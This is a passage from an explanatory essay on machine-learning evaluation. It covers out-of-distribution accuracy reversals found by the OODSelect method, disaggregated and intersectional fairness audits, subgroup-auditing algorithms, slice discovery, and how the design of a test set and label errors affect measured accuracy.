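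Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argued that earlier studies had missed reversals because of the models they chose. They returned to the tissue slides and retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 ordinary models. They added 24,000 models trained to rely on different features from one another. When they plotted the models from each network separately, accuracy at the new hospital often fell as accuracy at the training hospitals rose.

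When Teney and colleagues put all ten networks on one plot and kept only the ordinary models with ten passes, the points formed a vertical band and the downward trends were no longer visible. Pooling the models hid the reversal, as pooling images can. The researchers also found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets, but said that it is difficult to estimate how common these patterns are.

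Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a change of data exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line, so on this argument they cannot test for the fault they were built to detect. If background and animal go together at the new camera as they did at the old ones, a model that relies on the background will pass. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break such links.

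### How OODSelect works

If whole benchmarks are poor tests of spurious correlations, parts of them might still be good ones. Salaudeen and colleagues presented a method for finding those parts, OODSelect, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It needs no labels for day, night, sex or anything else. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on data from the same source or sources.
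2. Measure each model's in-distribution accuracy on held-out data from those sources.
3. Run every model on every example from a new source, and record the results in a grid with one row per model and one column per example. A cell is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong.
4. Choose a subset size S, and search for the S columns on which out-of-distribution accuracy has the most negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
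5. Calculate the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

Nobody can try every subset of 70,000 X-rays, so the search replaces the yes-or-no choice for each example j with a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. It then adjusts the weights by small steps to minimise

correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ·(S − Σsⱼ)².

The second term penalises any selection whose total weight differs from S, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The accuracies go through the probit function first. Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the search at subset sizes from ten examples to the whole test set, which shows how large the subset can get before its trend turns positive.

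The method is close to Miller and colleagues' adversary, since it picks the test after seeing the models' answers. It differs in step 5, which uses new models. An adversary who had only exploited the quirks of particular models would fail against new ones.

### What the search found

The most striking result came from the chest X-rays, where the correlation between the two accuracies fell from 0.86 to −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of the 71,433 images (77%). For Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues trained models on three camera locations and tested them on a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 images and −0.77 on a selected 1,000. The selection left out images such as centred bobcats in daylight and kept images such as partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, which makes it similar to the invented day and night example.

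Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or below as a reversal. For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset they list that meets this standard. The last column is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Test data | Examples | Correlation, all | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
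|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
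| Sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The paper gives two correlations for the 55,000 X-rays, −0.60 in its main text and −0.46 (standard error 0.14) in the detailed results used here. The finding holds with either value, because the correlation at 50,000 images is −0.83.

The rank correlations matter more. Salaudeen and colleagues say that these correlations do not change the conclusions, which is true for the X-rays and online comments. But for hospital 5 and the sketches, the rank correlation on the subset is positive. Most models there keep roughly their usual order, and a few with unusual scores seem to cause the negative figure. The evidence for large reversed subsets is strong for two of the seven test sets, reasonable for three and weak for two.

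Results on the tissue slides also depend heavily on which models are tested. Miller and colleagues found no clear trend, Teney and colleagues found downward trends within families of closely related models, and Salaudeen and colleagues found correlations of 0.80 and 0.99 before selecting any images. The data splits may differ too, but a set of models that ranges from very weak to very strong will tend to produce a neat upward line, whatever the trend among the strong ones.

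### How far the controls reach

A search through tens of thousands of examples will find some pattern, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked several ways the result could be meaningless. Random subsets of the same size kept the upward trend, with a correlation of 0.84 for 55,000 random X-rays, so shrinking the test set does not cause a reversal.

They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to tune it and 20% for the reported correlations. They also tried a stricter split by type of network, so that all the models of one common design, for example, were in either the search or the final test. The correlations changed in strength, but the reversal on the X-rays remained, so whatever the selected images have in common affects networks of quite different designs.

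To check whether the selected examples were simply the hardest ones, Salaudeen and colleagues also computed correlations on the examples that the most models got wrong. They report correlations near zero, as one would expect if every model fails on these examples. That holds for the smallest sets, but the correlation was −0.44 for the 7,500 most-misclassified X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 most-misclassified slides from hospital 5. These reversals are weaker than the ones OODSelect found at the same sizes, but wrong labels could still explain part of the effect. OODSelect has no filter like the one Kaplun and colleagues used.

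Selecting the images least similar to the training data, as measured by CLIP, didn't help either, because those subsets often had positive correlations. An image can look very unusual without misleading the better models, so a hospital couldn't find the reversed cases by flagging strange-looking X-rays.

### What a reversed subset means

The 77% figure is the size of a subset on which better models tend to do worse on average. It isn't the share of patients for whom they do worse, because the correlation of −0.3 is a loose tendency across hundreds of models and describes an average over the subset. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst one for 6–75% of the new data. Those figures match the subset sizes in the paper, which rounds the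 X-ray figure differently, but a correlation of −0.3 doesn't imply that the best model ranks last.

A subset of images can show a downward trend even when better models do better on most of its images. Suppose each image has a score for how much more often better models get it right, which is negative if they get it right less often. On the ordinary accuracy scale, the trend for a subset is the average of its images' scores. If 20 out of 100 images score −3, 57 score +1 and 23 score +10, the average is +2.27, so the pooled trend is upwards. Without the 23 images that score +10, the total is −60 + 57 = −3, a slight downward trend, even though better models do worse on only 20 of the remaining 77 images.

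The same arithmetic explains why the method can show that reversals exist but not how common they are. The search discards the images on which better models gain most until the trend in the rest turns negative, and real patients are not sorted this way. The conference abstract uses the appropriately cautious wording that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of aggregation, while another version of the paper uses "is often".

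Correlation also measures how regular a decline is, not how steep. If accuracy on the subset consistently fell by a tenth of a point for every ten-point gain in in-distribution accuracy, the correlation would be close to −1, but the decline would be too small to require action. A hospital choosing between two models would want the loss in percentage points, as Kaplun and colleagues reported it.

The X-rays come with patient and clinical records, so Salaudeen and colleagues could compare the patients in the subset with those in the full set. The share with no abnormal finding was almost the same, at 39% and 38%, so a change in the proportion of healthy patients doesn't explain the reversal. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices differed significantly, as did a label for less common pleural conditions (those of the lining of the lungs), at 68% in the subset against 61% in the full set.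 Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest. The modest over-representation of pleural conditions in the subset is indirect evidence for that. A direct test would plot every model's accuracy on all patients with pleural conditions, which is an ordinary disaggregated evaluation.

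Most of the other datasets have no such records. Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models caption the images and suggest what distinguished the selected ones. The suggestions for the wildlife photographs, which included frost, motion blur and glare, were plausible, but one suggestion for a set of everyday photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers call the results inconsistent and point out that models can use features that people cannot see or name.

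The reversal did not appear in every kind of model. Vision-language models, which learn from images with text, can classify pictures without being trained specifically on the benchmark. Their correlations on the selected subsets were all positive, from 0.62 on the everyday photographs to 1.00 on the tissue slides. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as proof of robustness, because the home and away sets were either both new to these models or both already in their training data, so comparing the two is not meaningful. So far, the reversals have been found in models trained for one task on a known source, a description that fits many medical systems but not general-purpose ones.

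There is also a more basic disagreement about whether a pattern that holds on average in new data should be called spurious. One could call it useful if relying on it improves the pooled score at a new hospital. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that some harmful patterns are everywhere. Occupation and gender are linked in most data, so a recommendation system that relies on the link will score well on both old and new data while failing the people who do not fit it. Here the robustness argument becomes a fairness argument, because it rests on how the system should treat the minority and not on its overall performance.

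### Which of these findings the fairness audits anticipated

Fairness audits came first in showing that an average can hide poor performance in one group. *Gender Shades* showed this for darker-skinned women in 2018, and the demonstration doesn't depend on the rows being people. However, Zech and colleagues' X-ray study appeared the same year, so robustness research also had an early example.

Showing that a group is left behind as average performance improves requires measuring the gap for each of a series of models. Object recognition across countries is the natural place to look, since country and household income describe both the people who own the objects and the source of the photographs. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested publicly available systems on household items from around the world and found that they did relatively poorly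 on items common in countries with low household incomes.

DeVries and colleagues traced the drop mainly to two causes. The same kind of object can look different, as dish soap does, or turn up in a different place, as when a toothbrush is kept outside the bathroom. The link between toothbrushes and bathrooms is a textbook spurious correlation. It helps a system recognise toothbrushes in the homes that supplied most of its training photographs but misleads it in others.

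*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) breaks such differences down by type of object. Photographs of roofs from low-income and high-income homes differ most in the kind of roof, its pose and its size in the picture, while those of kitchen sinks differ in shape, pose and background. Photographs of chickens differ between Europe and Africa in pose, colour and how much of the bird is visible. A developer could use this breakdown, but not a single score for each country, to decide which photographs to collect.

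Evidence that systems work less well in poorer homes does not show whether newer systems have narrowed or widened the gap. The satellite result from Miller and colleagues gives some reason for optimism, since better models were also better in their worst region. But if performance improved more slowly there than elsewhere, that region would still fall further behind as models got better. Fairness researchers did consider how gaps might grow, but through the loss of users and their data rather than through improvements in the model. Liang and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Hashimoto and colleagues on how users whom a system serves badly may leave, which widens the gap over time.

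Robustness research's main addition is the finding that better models can do worse on part of the data. The face audits could hardly have found this trend because they compared only a handful of finished products. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's classifier made fewer errors than IBM's in all four groups, so a customer choosing between those two on the pooled score would have picked the better one for everyone, though it was still poor for darker-skinned women. Face++ did better than Microsoft on darker-skinned men despite a lower pooled accuracy, but one such reversal among three products doesn't establish a trend. Across hundreds of models, accuracy on the selected X-rays tended to fall as in-distribution accuracy rose.

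Several groups deserve credit for this addition. Kaplun and colleagues found a correctly labelled set with a reversed trend three years before OODSelect, and Liang and colleagues had also found the pattern in named subpopulations. OODSelect studied reversals at a larger scale and showed that they were present in benchmarks researchers already used to measure robustness.

### Borrowing and resemblance

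Two fields can produce similar tables independently, so it helps to separate the links between them that can be documented from those that only seem likely.

The clearest link between fairness auditing and robustness research is CivilComments, the WILDS dataset of online comments labeled with the identities they mention. It comes from a 2019 paper by Borkan and colleagues on measuring unintended bias in text classifiers. Salaudeen and colleagues took it from WILDS, trained 710 language models and found the reversed subset of 25,000 comments. Fairness researchers had built the dataset to compare groups of people, and it supplied one of the two strongest cases of hidden failure in the robustness literature. Salaudeen and colleagues didn't use the identity labels in their search, so their result doesn't show whether the reversal falls on comments about any particular group.

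The two fields also share researchers. The OODSelect paper refers readers to the fairness study by Pfohl and colleagues for advice on interpreting subset performance, and Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both. According to Jarvis, Ghassemi's group had earlier shown that medical models can link age, gender and race to diagnoses for no good reason.

The face audits had less influence on this research. Kaplun and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both cite *Gender Shades* for its example of a model that does well on average but fails a particular group. The OODSelect paper does not cite it. That paper started from accuracy on the line, and its method comes from an argument about spurious correlations. The audits and OODSelect both break down an average, but the auditors chose groups based on who might be harmed, while OODSelect chooses examples based on how the models behave.

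## Choosing which groups and domains to report, alone and in combination

The failures a reader can see depend on which rows are reported, as the invented X-ray table showed. Barocas and colleagues set out the questions involved in choosing groups of people, and each has a counterpart for choosing hospitals and cameras.

### What the rows are for

An evaluator may want to show that a gap exists or to find its cause. Reporting accuracy by hospital is enough to show that a chest X-ray model fails somewhere. If its accuracy is 61% at Hospital 3, the staff there know not to rely on it, but not whether the problem comes from the scanner, the patients or the way local doctors label images. To find out, the evaluator needs to break down the results by suspected causes, such as scanner model.

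An evaluation can also be confirmatory or exploratory. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated beforehand and must account for every other factor that affects performance. An exploratory one looks for gaps that deserve a closer test. Barocas and colleagues class most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory because confirmatory ones are so hard to design. NIST's 2019 study, for example, found more false negatives for Asian people than for Black or white people, though NIST noted that the time between the photographs in each pair might explain the difference.

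Suppose the evaluator wants to compare two hospitals that use different mixes of scanners. Testing on each hospital's usual mix shows what its patients experience but not why. Testing only images from one scanner model makes the comparison fairer but hides any failure on the others. Reporting every scanner at every hospital gives the most information but needs the most data. In a face detection example from Barocas and colleagues, poor lighting harms performance more for people with darker skin, so a test only in good light would miss that gap.

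### Categories, properties and labels

Race and gender are social categories, whereas skin tone and hairstyle are observable properties. Social categories matter because they shape how people are treated, but their meanings vary between places and they can be hard to assign. Observable properties avoid some of these problems, but a result about hairstyle doesn't support a conclusion about gender.

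Hospital name and region are the nearest equivalents of a social category, because each stands for many things at once, including equipment, patients and staff habits. Scanner model and image resolution are more like skin tone. A row for a named hospital identifies who can act on the result, but it is of little use elsewhere, because a hospital considering buying the model won't find its own name in the table, though it may find its scanner. It makes sense to report both kinds of group where the data allow.

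Groups based on observable properties still need boundaries. Barocas and colleagues ask how short hair must be to count as short, and an evaluator who splits images by resolution must likewise decide which resolutions count as low. A different cut-off can make a gap appear or vanish, so the evaluator should choose the cut-off before seeing any scores.

Group labels for people can come from official documents, the people themselves, or annotators or software that infer them from appearance. Documents may record a gender that a person does not identify with, and inferred labels may be wrong or unwelcome. Some people may not want a dataset to record their group, regardless of what an evaluation might reveal. Labels for hospitals and cameras raise fewer of these objections, but wrong labels still distort the results. Suppose two groups of equal size have accuracies a and b, and a share e of each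 group carries the other group's label, regardless of whether the model was right. The measured gap is then (1 − 2e)(a − b). If 10% of the labels are wrong, a 20-point gap is measured as 16 points.

### How product teams choose

Madaio, Egede and colleagues studied how 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies approached these choices in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021). The teams worked on products such as text prediction, chatbots and fraud detection. The researchers interviewed a manager from each team. Seven teams then designed a disaggregated evaluation in two 90-minute workshops, using a procedure adapted from Barocas and colleagues.

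The teams identified many more groups than one evaluation could cover. Deciding which to keep prompted more discussion than any other step, but little agreement. Participants weighed how severe the harm seemed, how easily they could collect data or fix the gap, how bad the publicity might be, and what customers or markets needed.

These considerations can all lead a team away from the people its product serves worst. Many teams had no process for asking affected people about harm, so they had to guess its severity. One participant suggested multiplying severity by the share of users affected, which favours large groups. Another mentioned British English as a problem the team could fix quickly, although Madaio and colleagues doubt that its speakers get especially poor service. Concern about publicity favours people who can make a complaint go viral. Market priorities favour languages such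 as North American English, and one manager worried that speakers of other languages would fall further behind if they got a useful feature two years later.

Participants wanted to consult affected people and outside experts but usually had no way to do so. They relied on their own experience instead, and some considered testing on data from colleagues. One pointed out that colleagues' data would cover only people who "type like us, talk like us". The same participant wanted the company to list the groups that every team must at least consider.

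The study was small, and most of the teams worked on language products. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so the participants probably cared about the subject more than most developers do. The problem persists. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners in 23 countries, also found that practitioners need to agree with stakeholders on how to define and measure fairness.

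Similar pressures probably affect the choice of domains. A developer can most easily get test images from hospitals it already works with, which may also have supplied its training data. The resulting table would leave out the hospitals where the model is most likely to fail.

### From Crenshaw's argument to an interaction

Even a good list of single groups can miss people who belong to two of them. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made this argument about US discrimination law in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which examined how courts had treated claims by Black women.

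In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women challenged a system that laid off the most recently hired workers first. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a recession. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although they were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race case against the company. It would not let the plaintiffs combine the two claims, partly because it feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

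In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the court did not allow a Black woman to represent all women or all Black employees, so she could use only statistics about Black women. There were so few of them that two more promotions would have brought their number among supervisors up to the expected level, and the court did not accept so small a shortfall as proof of discrimination. An evaluator who reports broad rows can likewise hide a group, but one who splits them can be left with too few people in each row to prove anything.

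Crenshaw compares discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where an accident may involve cars from one direction or several. Discrimination can harm Black women in the way it harms white women, in the way it harms Black men, in both ways at once, or in a way specific to Black women.

The nearest statistical idea is an interaction, which means that the effect of one attribute depends on another. If aᵢⱼ is the accuracy for value i of one attribute and value j of the other, the interaction is

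(a₁₁ − a₁₂) − (a₂₁ − a₂₂).

In *Gender Shades*, IBM's error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for women than for men among lighter-skinned people, but 22.7 points higher among darker-skinned people. The gender gap was therefore about 16 points larger among darker-skinned people, an interaction that separate rows for gender and skin type cannot show.

### Two hospitals and two scanners

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an extreme example of what they call fairness gerrymandering. A population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier approves every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. It approves half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair on either attribute alone, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

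The same thing can happen with domains. Suppose that two hospitals each have two scanners, and the test set contains 250 X-rays from each combination:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Both scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Hospital 2 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Both hospitals | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A report with one row for each hospital and one for each scanner would show 75% accuracy in all four rows. It would look the same if the model were 75% accurate for every combination of hospital and scanner. But the model is only 50% accurate for patients who have scanner B at Hospital 1, which is no better than guessing if the question has a yes-or-no answer. This could happen if each hospital kept one scanner for its sickest patients and the two hospitals chose different scanners.

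Gaps will rarely cancel out so exactly, but they can cancel in part. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) looked for this problem in four real datasets, on crime in US communities, bar exam results, student performance and income. Classifiers trained to have similar false positive rates across the groups within each protected attribute often still had substantial gaps for subgroups that combined several attributes. The researchers measured these gaps on the training data, so the sizes may not carry over to new data, but the results show that the problem can arise without anyone deliberately creating it.

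### The cost of reporting every combination

A table with a row for every combination of attributes grows very quickly as attributes are added. Five attributes with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 rows, so a test set of 10,000 examples has fewer than ten per row on average.

The average also overstates how many examples most cells contain, because real groups differ in size. Suppose each of the five attributes splits the data into shares of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, independently of the others. The largest cell would have about 1,680 of the 10,000 examples. The smallest would have a share of 0.05⁵, so the test set would need 3.2 million examples to contain one from it on average.

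Attributes of real people produce similar numbers. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 subgroups in a European example with three binary attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, before adding age. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) describes a US census dataset with 32,000 people in its training set. More than 85% of them are white, and the smallest racial groups have only hundreds of people before any further split.

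One advantage of fine rows is that good results in every cell guarantee good single-factor rows. Morina and colleagues prove that if their measures of fairness hold to a given tolerance across all the full combinations, they also hold for every broader group. The same is broadly true of accuracy, because a hospital's accuracy cannot be lower than its worst scanner's. The hospital example shows that good single-factor rows do not guarantee good results in every cell.

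One compromise is to report every pair of attributes. Five attributes form ten pairs with 16 cells each, for a total of 160 rows averaging 625 examples each. This would reveal the failure in the hospital example, but not one that appears only when three factors occur together.

### Naming a few combinations in advance

Evaluators who report only some combinations need a reason for choosing each one. They may expect a failure through a likely mechanism, such as the effect of poor light on photographs of darker skin, or the group may already be disadvantaged, so that a further failure would make its situation worse. For domains, an evaluator might report results for a particular scanner at a particular hospital because staff there use it in an unusual way.

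Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, apply this approach to language models that answer surveys in place of people. They ask researchers to specify subgroups and a limit on acceptable discrepancy before checking how well the model's answers match human ones. The limit matters as much as the subgroups, because a developer who sets it afterwards can always choose one that the model meets.

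A short list of groups and domains leaves enough data for each row, and readers can understand every entry. But it can reveal only the failures that someone thought to look for.

### Searching for the worst subgroup

Kearns and colleagues propose an algorithm, the auditor, that searches a large class of subgroups for the one a model treats most differently from everyone else. For false positives, meaning healthy patients whom an X-ray model flags as sick, it works as follows:

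1. Choose the attributes that may define a subgroup, such as hospital, scanner and age. The auditor uses only these, the true answers and the model's decisions, so an outsider can run it without seeing the model's other inputs.
2. Choose which subgroups to allow. In their experiments, each attribute has a weight, and a subgroup contains everyone whose weighted total passes a cut-off.
3. Take the healthy patients and calculate the model's overall false positive rate. Give each patient a score of 1 minus that rate if the model flagged them, and 0 minus that rate if it did not.
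4. Fit a regression that predicts these scores from the chosen attributes. The patients with predicted scores above zero form a candidate subgroup with too many false positives. Reverse the signs and repeat to find one with too few.
5. Multiply the size of each candidate subgroup by its gap. If the larger result exceeds a tolerance γ, return that subgroup as evidence of unfairness.

The condition that every subgroup g must meet is

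α(g) · β(g) ≤ γ,

where α(g) is the share of all patients who are healthy and belong to g, and β(g) is the difference between the false positive rate in g and the overall rate.

The regression works because finding a subgroup that the model treats differently is essentially the same problem as predicting the model's decisions from the attributes better than a simple guess. Ordinary learning software can therefore do the search. But this prediction problem is intractable in the worst case, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes, so an audit that finds no such subgroup does not prove that none exists.

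The search can fail in the hospital example. An evaluator can audit accuracy by counting errors of any kind instead of false positives. Each bad cell holds a quarter of the images and falls 25 points below the overall accuracy, so its size times its gap is 0.0625, while this product is zero for every single-factor row. Although the allowed subgroups include each bad cell, a linear regression on hospital and scanner finds no pattern, because neither factor predicts errors on its own. The evaluator would have to add a column for each hospital–scanner pair, which requires some suspicion that pairs matter. Automatic search therefore reduces the need to choose combinations in advance but does not remove it.

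The class of subgroups also needs a limit. Kearns and colleagues point out that if evaluators can define groups after seeing the results, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. They therefore restrict the search to classes with a bounded VC dimension, a measure of how many examples a class of rules can divide in every possible way. Auditors need more data to distinguish real gaps from chance when the class is more flexible.

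Developers can also use the auditor in training. In each round, a "Learner" fits a classifier that balances accuracy against unfairness to the subgroups found so far, and the auditor then looks for the worst remaining subgroup. Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. Always predicting low crime gave 30% error. The classifiers ranged from 21% error with no measured unfairness to 12% error with an unfairness of 0.025 on the size-times-gap scale.

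### Objections to weighting by size

Himmelreich and colleagues object that multiplying the gap by the group's size sets a lower standard for small groups. If γ is 0.01, the model's accuracy on a group that makes up half the data may differ from its overall accuracy by at most two points. The limit rises to ten points for a group that makes up 10% of the data and fifty points for one that makes up 2%. If a group makes up less than 1%, the model can get every member wrong and still meet the standard. Minorities who already face discrimination are often the smallest groups in a dataset.

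They also argue that the rule can discourage data collection. Suppose a model has 85% accuracy overall and 15% for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The group's share of the data times its accuracy gap is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the developer collects more data until the group makes up 20%, and the two accuracies stay the same, the product rises to 0.14 and the model fails. So a developer could make a model look fairer by testing it on fewer people from the group it serves worst.

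Kearns and colleagues have a partial answer to each objection. They multiply a group's gap by its size because nobody can reliably estimate the gap alone for a tiny group, whereas the product is a quantity for the whole dataset and is much easier to estimate. They also define size as a share of the population, so an evaluator who collects extra data from one group can weight it back to its true share. This weighting would remove the incentive to collect less data but would leave the lower standard for small groups. If the domains were clinics, a small clinic would still have little protection, although its patients need a working model as much as anyone.

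Himmelreich and colleagues suggest setting the same minimum accuracy c for every group and testing whether each group reaches it. For a group with n examples and measured accuracy m, they calculate the range

m ± 1.64·√(m(1 − m)/n).

An "optimist" assumes the model is good enough unless the top of some group's range falls below the minimum, c. A "pessimist" accepts the model only if the bottom of every group's range is above c. Suppose a model gets five of ten X-rays right in one cell, which gives a range of about 24% to 76%. If c is 75%, the optimist would accept the model and the pessimist would not.

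This approach applies one standard to all groups, whatever their share of the data. But Himmelreich and colleagues admit that the optimist's rule can reward a developer for collecting little data, because a small group rarely provides enough evidence of failure. In their experiments on 18 datasets, both measures tended to rise as the amount of data grew, which they take as a sign that the rule creates no perverse incentive in practice. However, they trained the models on the growing samples, so the models themselves could have improved. A developer who collects more test data for a finished model can't expect a better score for that reason. They present the rules as illustrations that still need a correction for testing many groups at once.

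### Finding weak slices without labels

An auditor can report results by hospital, scanner or age only if someone has recorded that information. Without such records, evaluators can use slice discovery, which looks for sets of similar examples on which a model does badly. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses slice discovery to compare language models, early methods searched recorded attributes, while later ones such as George, Spotlight and Domino use representations that a model has learned from the data.

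*AIA²* (2026) describes one such method for text. A pretrained network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The method adds the classifier's predicted probabilities to this list and clusters the combined lists. Because the clusters reflect both content and the classifier's behaviour, they can reveal similar texts on which the classifier makes similar mistakes. Clustering by predictions alone would mix unrelated texts.

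Researchers test slice discovery methods on data with known weak slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses Precision@10, which takes the ten examples most likely to belong to each discovered slice and counts how many come from a given known slice. Each known slice gets the score of its best match, and the final figure is the average of these scores. The test is generous because a method can get a perfect score on a slice of a thousand examples by finding only ten of them, and it is not penalized for also proposing meaningless slices. *CB-SLICE* also reports a second measure that is not limited to the top ten.

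A discovered slice may also be hard to use. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical images, warns that such groups may be "clinically opaque" and ties its own groups to attributes that people can interpret. A hospital can address failures on images from a portable scanner more easily than failures in a group labeled only "cluster 14".

### Rows fixed in advance and rows found by search

A developer who chooses which rows to report before testing cannot select them afterwards to make the model look better. Without a list set in advance, the developer could publish only the best twenty of 160 possible pair rows. A developer who already knows that the model fails at one hospital can still leave that hospital off the list. An outside evaluator, or a list that covers every hospital in the test data, would make this harder.

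Searching creates the opposite bias, because it picks out the worst results, and some of those are due to bad luck. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90% in all 1,024 cells, with ten examples in each. We would expect one or two cells to score 50% or less by chance, and a search would report them as severe failures.

The remedy is to test the discovered rows on fresh data. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) uses a strict version of this procedure, in which the researchers fix the selected slices before the test and keep the true group labels sealed until the evaluation ends. Its results show why the check matters, because the main search did not lead to the weak group. The classifiers had an average accuracy of 76.3%, and 57.3% in their worst group, but 98.8% on the slices that search selected. The search looked for examples with low predictive information, which is a different target from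 low accuracy.

An evaluator can confirm a row on new data only if there is a rule for assigning new examples to it. "Scanner B at Hospital 1" is such a rule, because it can be applied to next month's patients. OODSelect instead produces a list of particular images, so its subsets could be checked on new models but not on new images.

An evaluator with 10,000 X-rays could search half of them for subgroups on which the model does poorly, write down a rule defining each one, and measure those subgroups on the other half. A subgroup that makes up 2% of the data would have about 100 X-rays for the second test. The evaluator can still use all 10,000 to measure the subgroups chosen in advance, and can add any subgroup that also fails the second test to that list for the next evaluation.

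## Measuring each group and summarising the results

Once the rows are chosen, an evaluator has to find enough test examples for each. If examples are limited, the evaluator can divide them in two natural ways. A balanced test set has about the same number of examples in every row, so it measures every row about equally well. A representative test set matches the proportions the system will encounter in use, so its pooled score estimates accuracy in use.

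### Balanced and representative test sets

Suppose a developer can label 1,200 X-rays from three hospitals, which supply 80%, 15% and 5% of patients, and the model is 90% accurate at each. The table gives the number of X-rays and the margin of error (half the width of a 95% confidence interval) in percentage points.

| | Share of patients | Representative set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 80% | 960 (±1.9) | 400 (±2.9) |
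| Hospital 2 | 15% | 180 (±4.4) | 400 (±2.9) |
| Hospital 3 | 5% | 60 (±7.6) | 400 (±2.9) |
| Pooled accuracy in use | | 1,200 (±1.7) | 1,200 (±2.4) |

Balancing makes the pooled score a little less precise and the score for Hospital 3 much more precise. The pooled figure in the last column weights each hospital's accuracy by its share of patients: 0.80·a₁ + 0.15·a₂ + 0.05·a₃. The weights matter when accuracy differs between hospitals. If the accuracies were 94%, 92% and 61%, the plain average over the balanced set would be 82.3%, while the weighted figure, the accuracy patients would experience, would be 92.1%.

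Weighting cannot make 60 X-rays as informative as 400, so an evaluator who cares about the results for each group should start from a balanced set, or from a representative one with extra examples for the small groups. Barocas and colleagues say that a confirmatory evaluation needs a roughly balanced set with enough data on every group if it is to apply to future users.

Weights correct each row's share of the total, but they can't correct for unrepresentative data within a row. If the 400 X-rays from Hospital 3 all came from its newest scanner, no weight on that row would make up for the missing images from older scanners. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a shop that counts its customers with a wall-mounted camera. We would learn little about how well that system works by testing it on well-lit, front-facing portraits, even if they were well balanced by race and sex.

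Whether an evaluation set is representative or balanced tends to depend on where the data comes from. Records from the system's own use are representative almost by definition, but they may contain very few people from some groups. Collecting new data lets the evaluator choose any balance, but it costs much more, and taking part can burden people who are already disadvantaged. New collection can also miss these people. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many people with disabilities could not record and upload the speech or video samples that would have improved systems for people like them. A hospital with old computers may have similar trouble exporting its X-rays.

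### Wrong answers in the test set

All of this assumes that the correct answers in the test set, the "ground truth", really are correct. Suppose a yes-or-no model has true accuracy a, and a share e of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. Its measured accuracy is

a·(1 − e) + (1 − a)·e.

The second term counts the cases where the model and the label are both wrong and so agree. A model with 95% accuracy would score 95% at a hospital with perfect labels and 86% at one where a tenth of the labels are wrong, a nine-point gap caused entirely by the label errors.

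Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, ran into this problem while trying to repeat in India the speech-recognition audit by Koenecke and colleagues. They recorded 112 urban and rural school and college students who all spoke English as a second language. They paid freelancers to transcribe the recordings, and compared those transcripts with the output of systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The systems appeared to do much worse on rural speakers.

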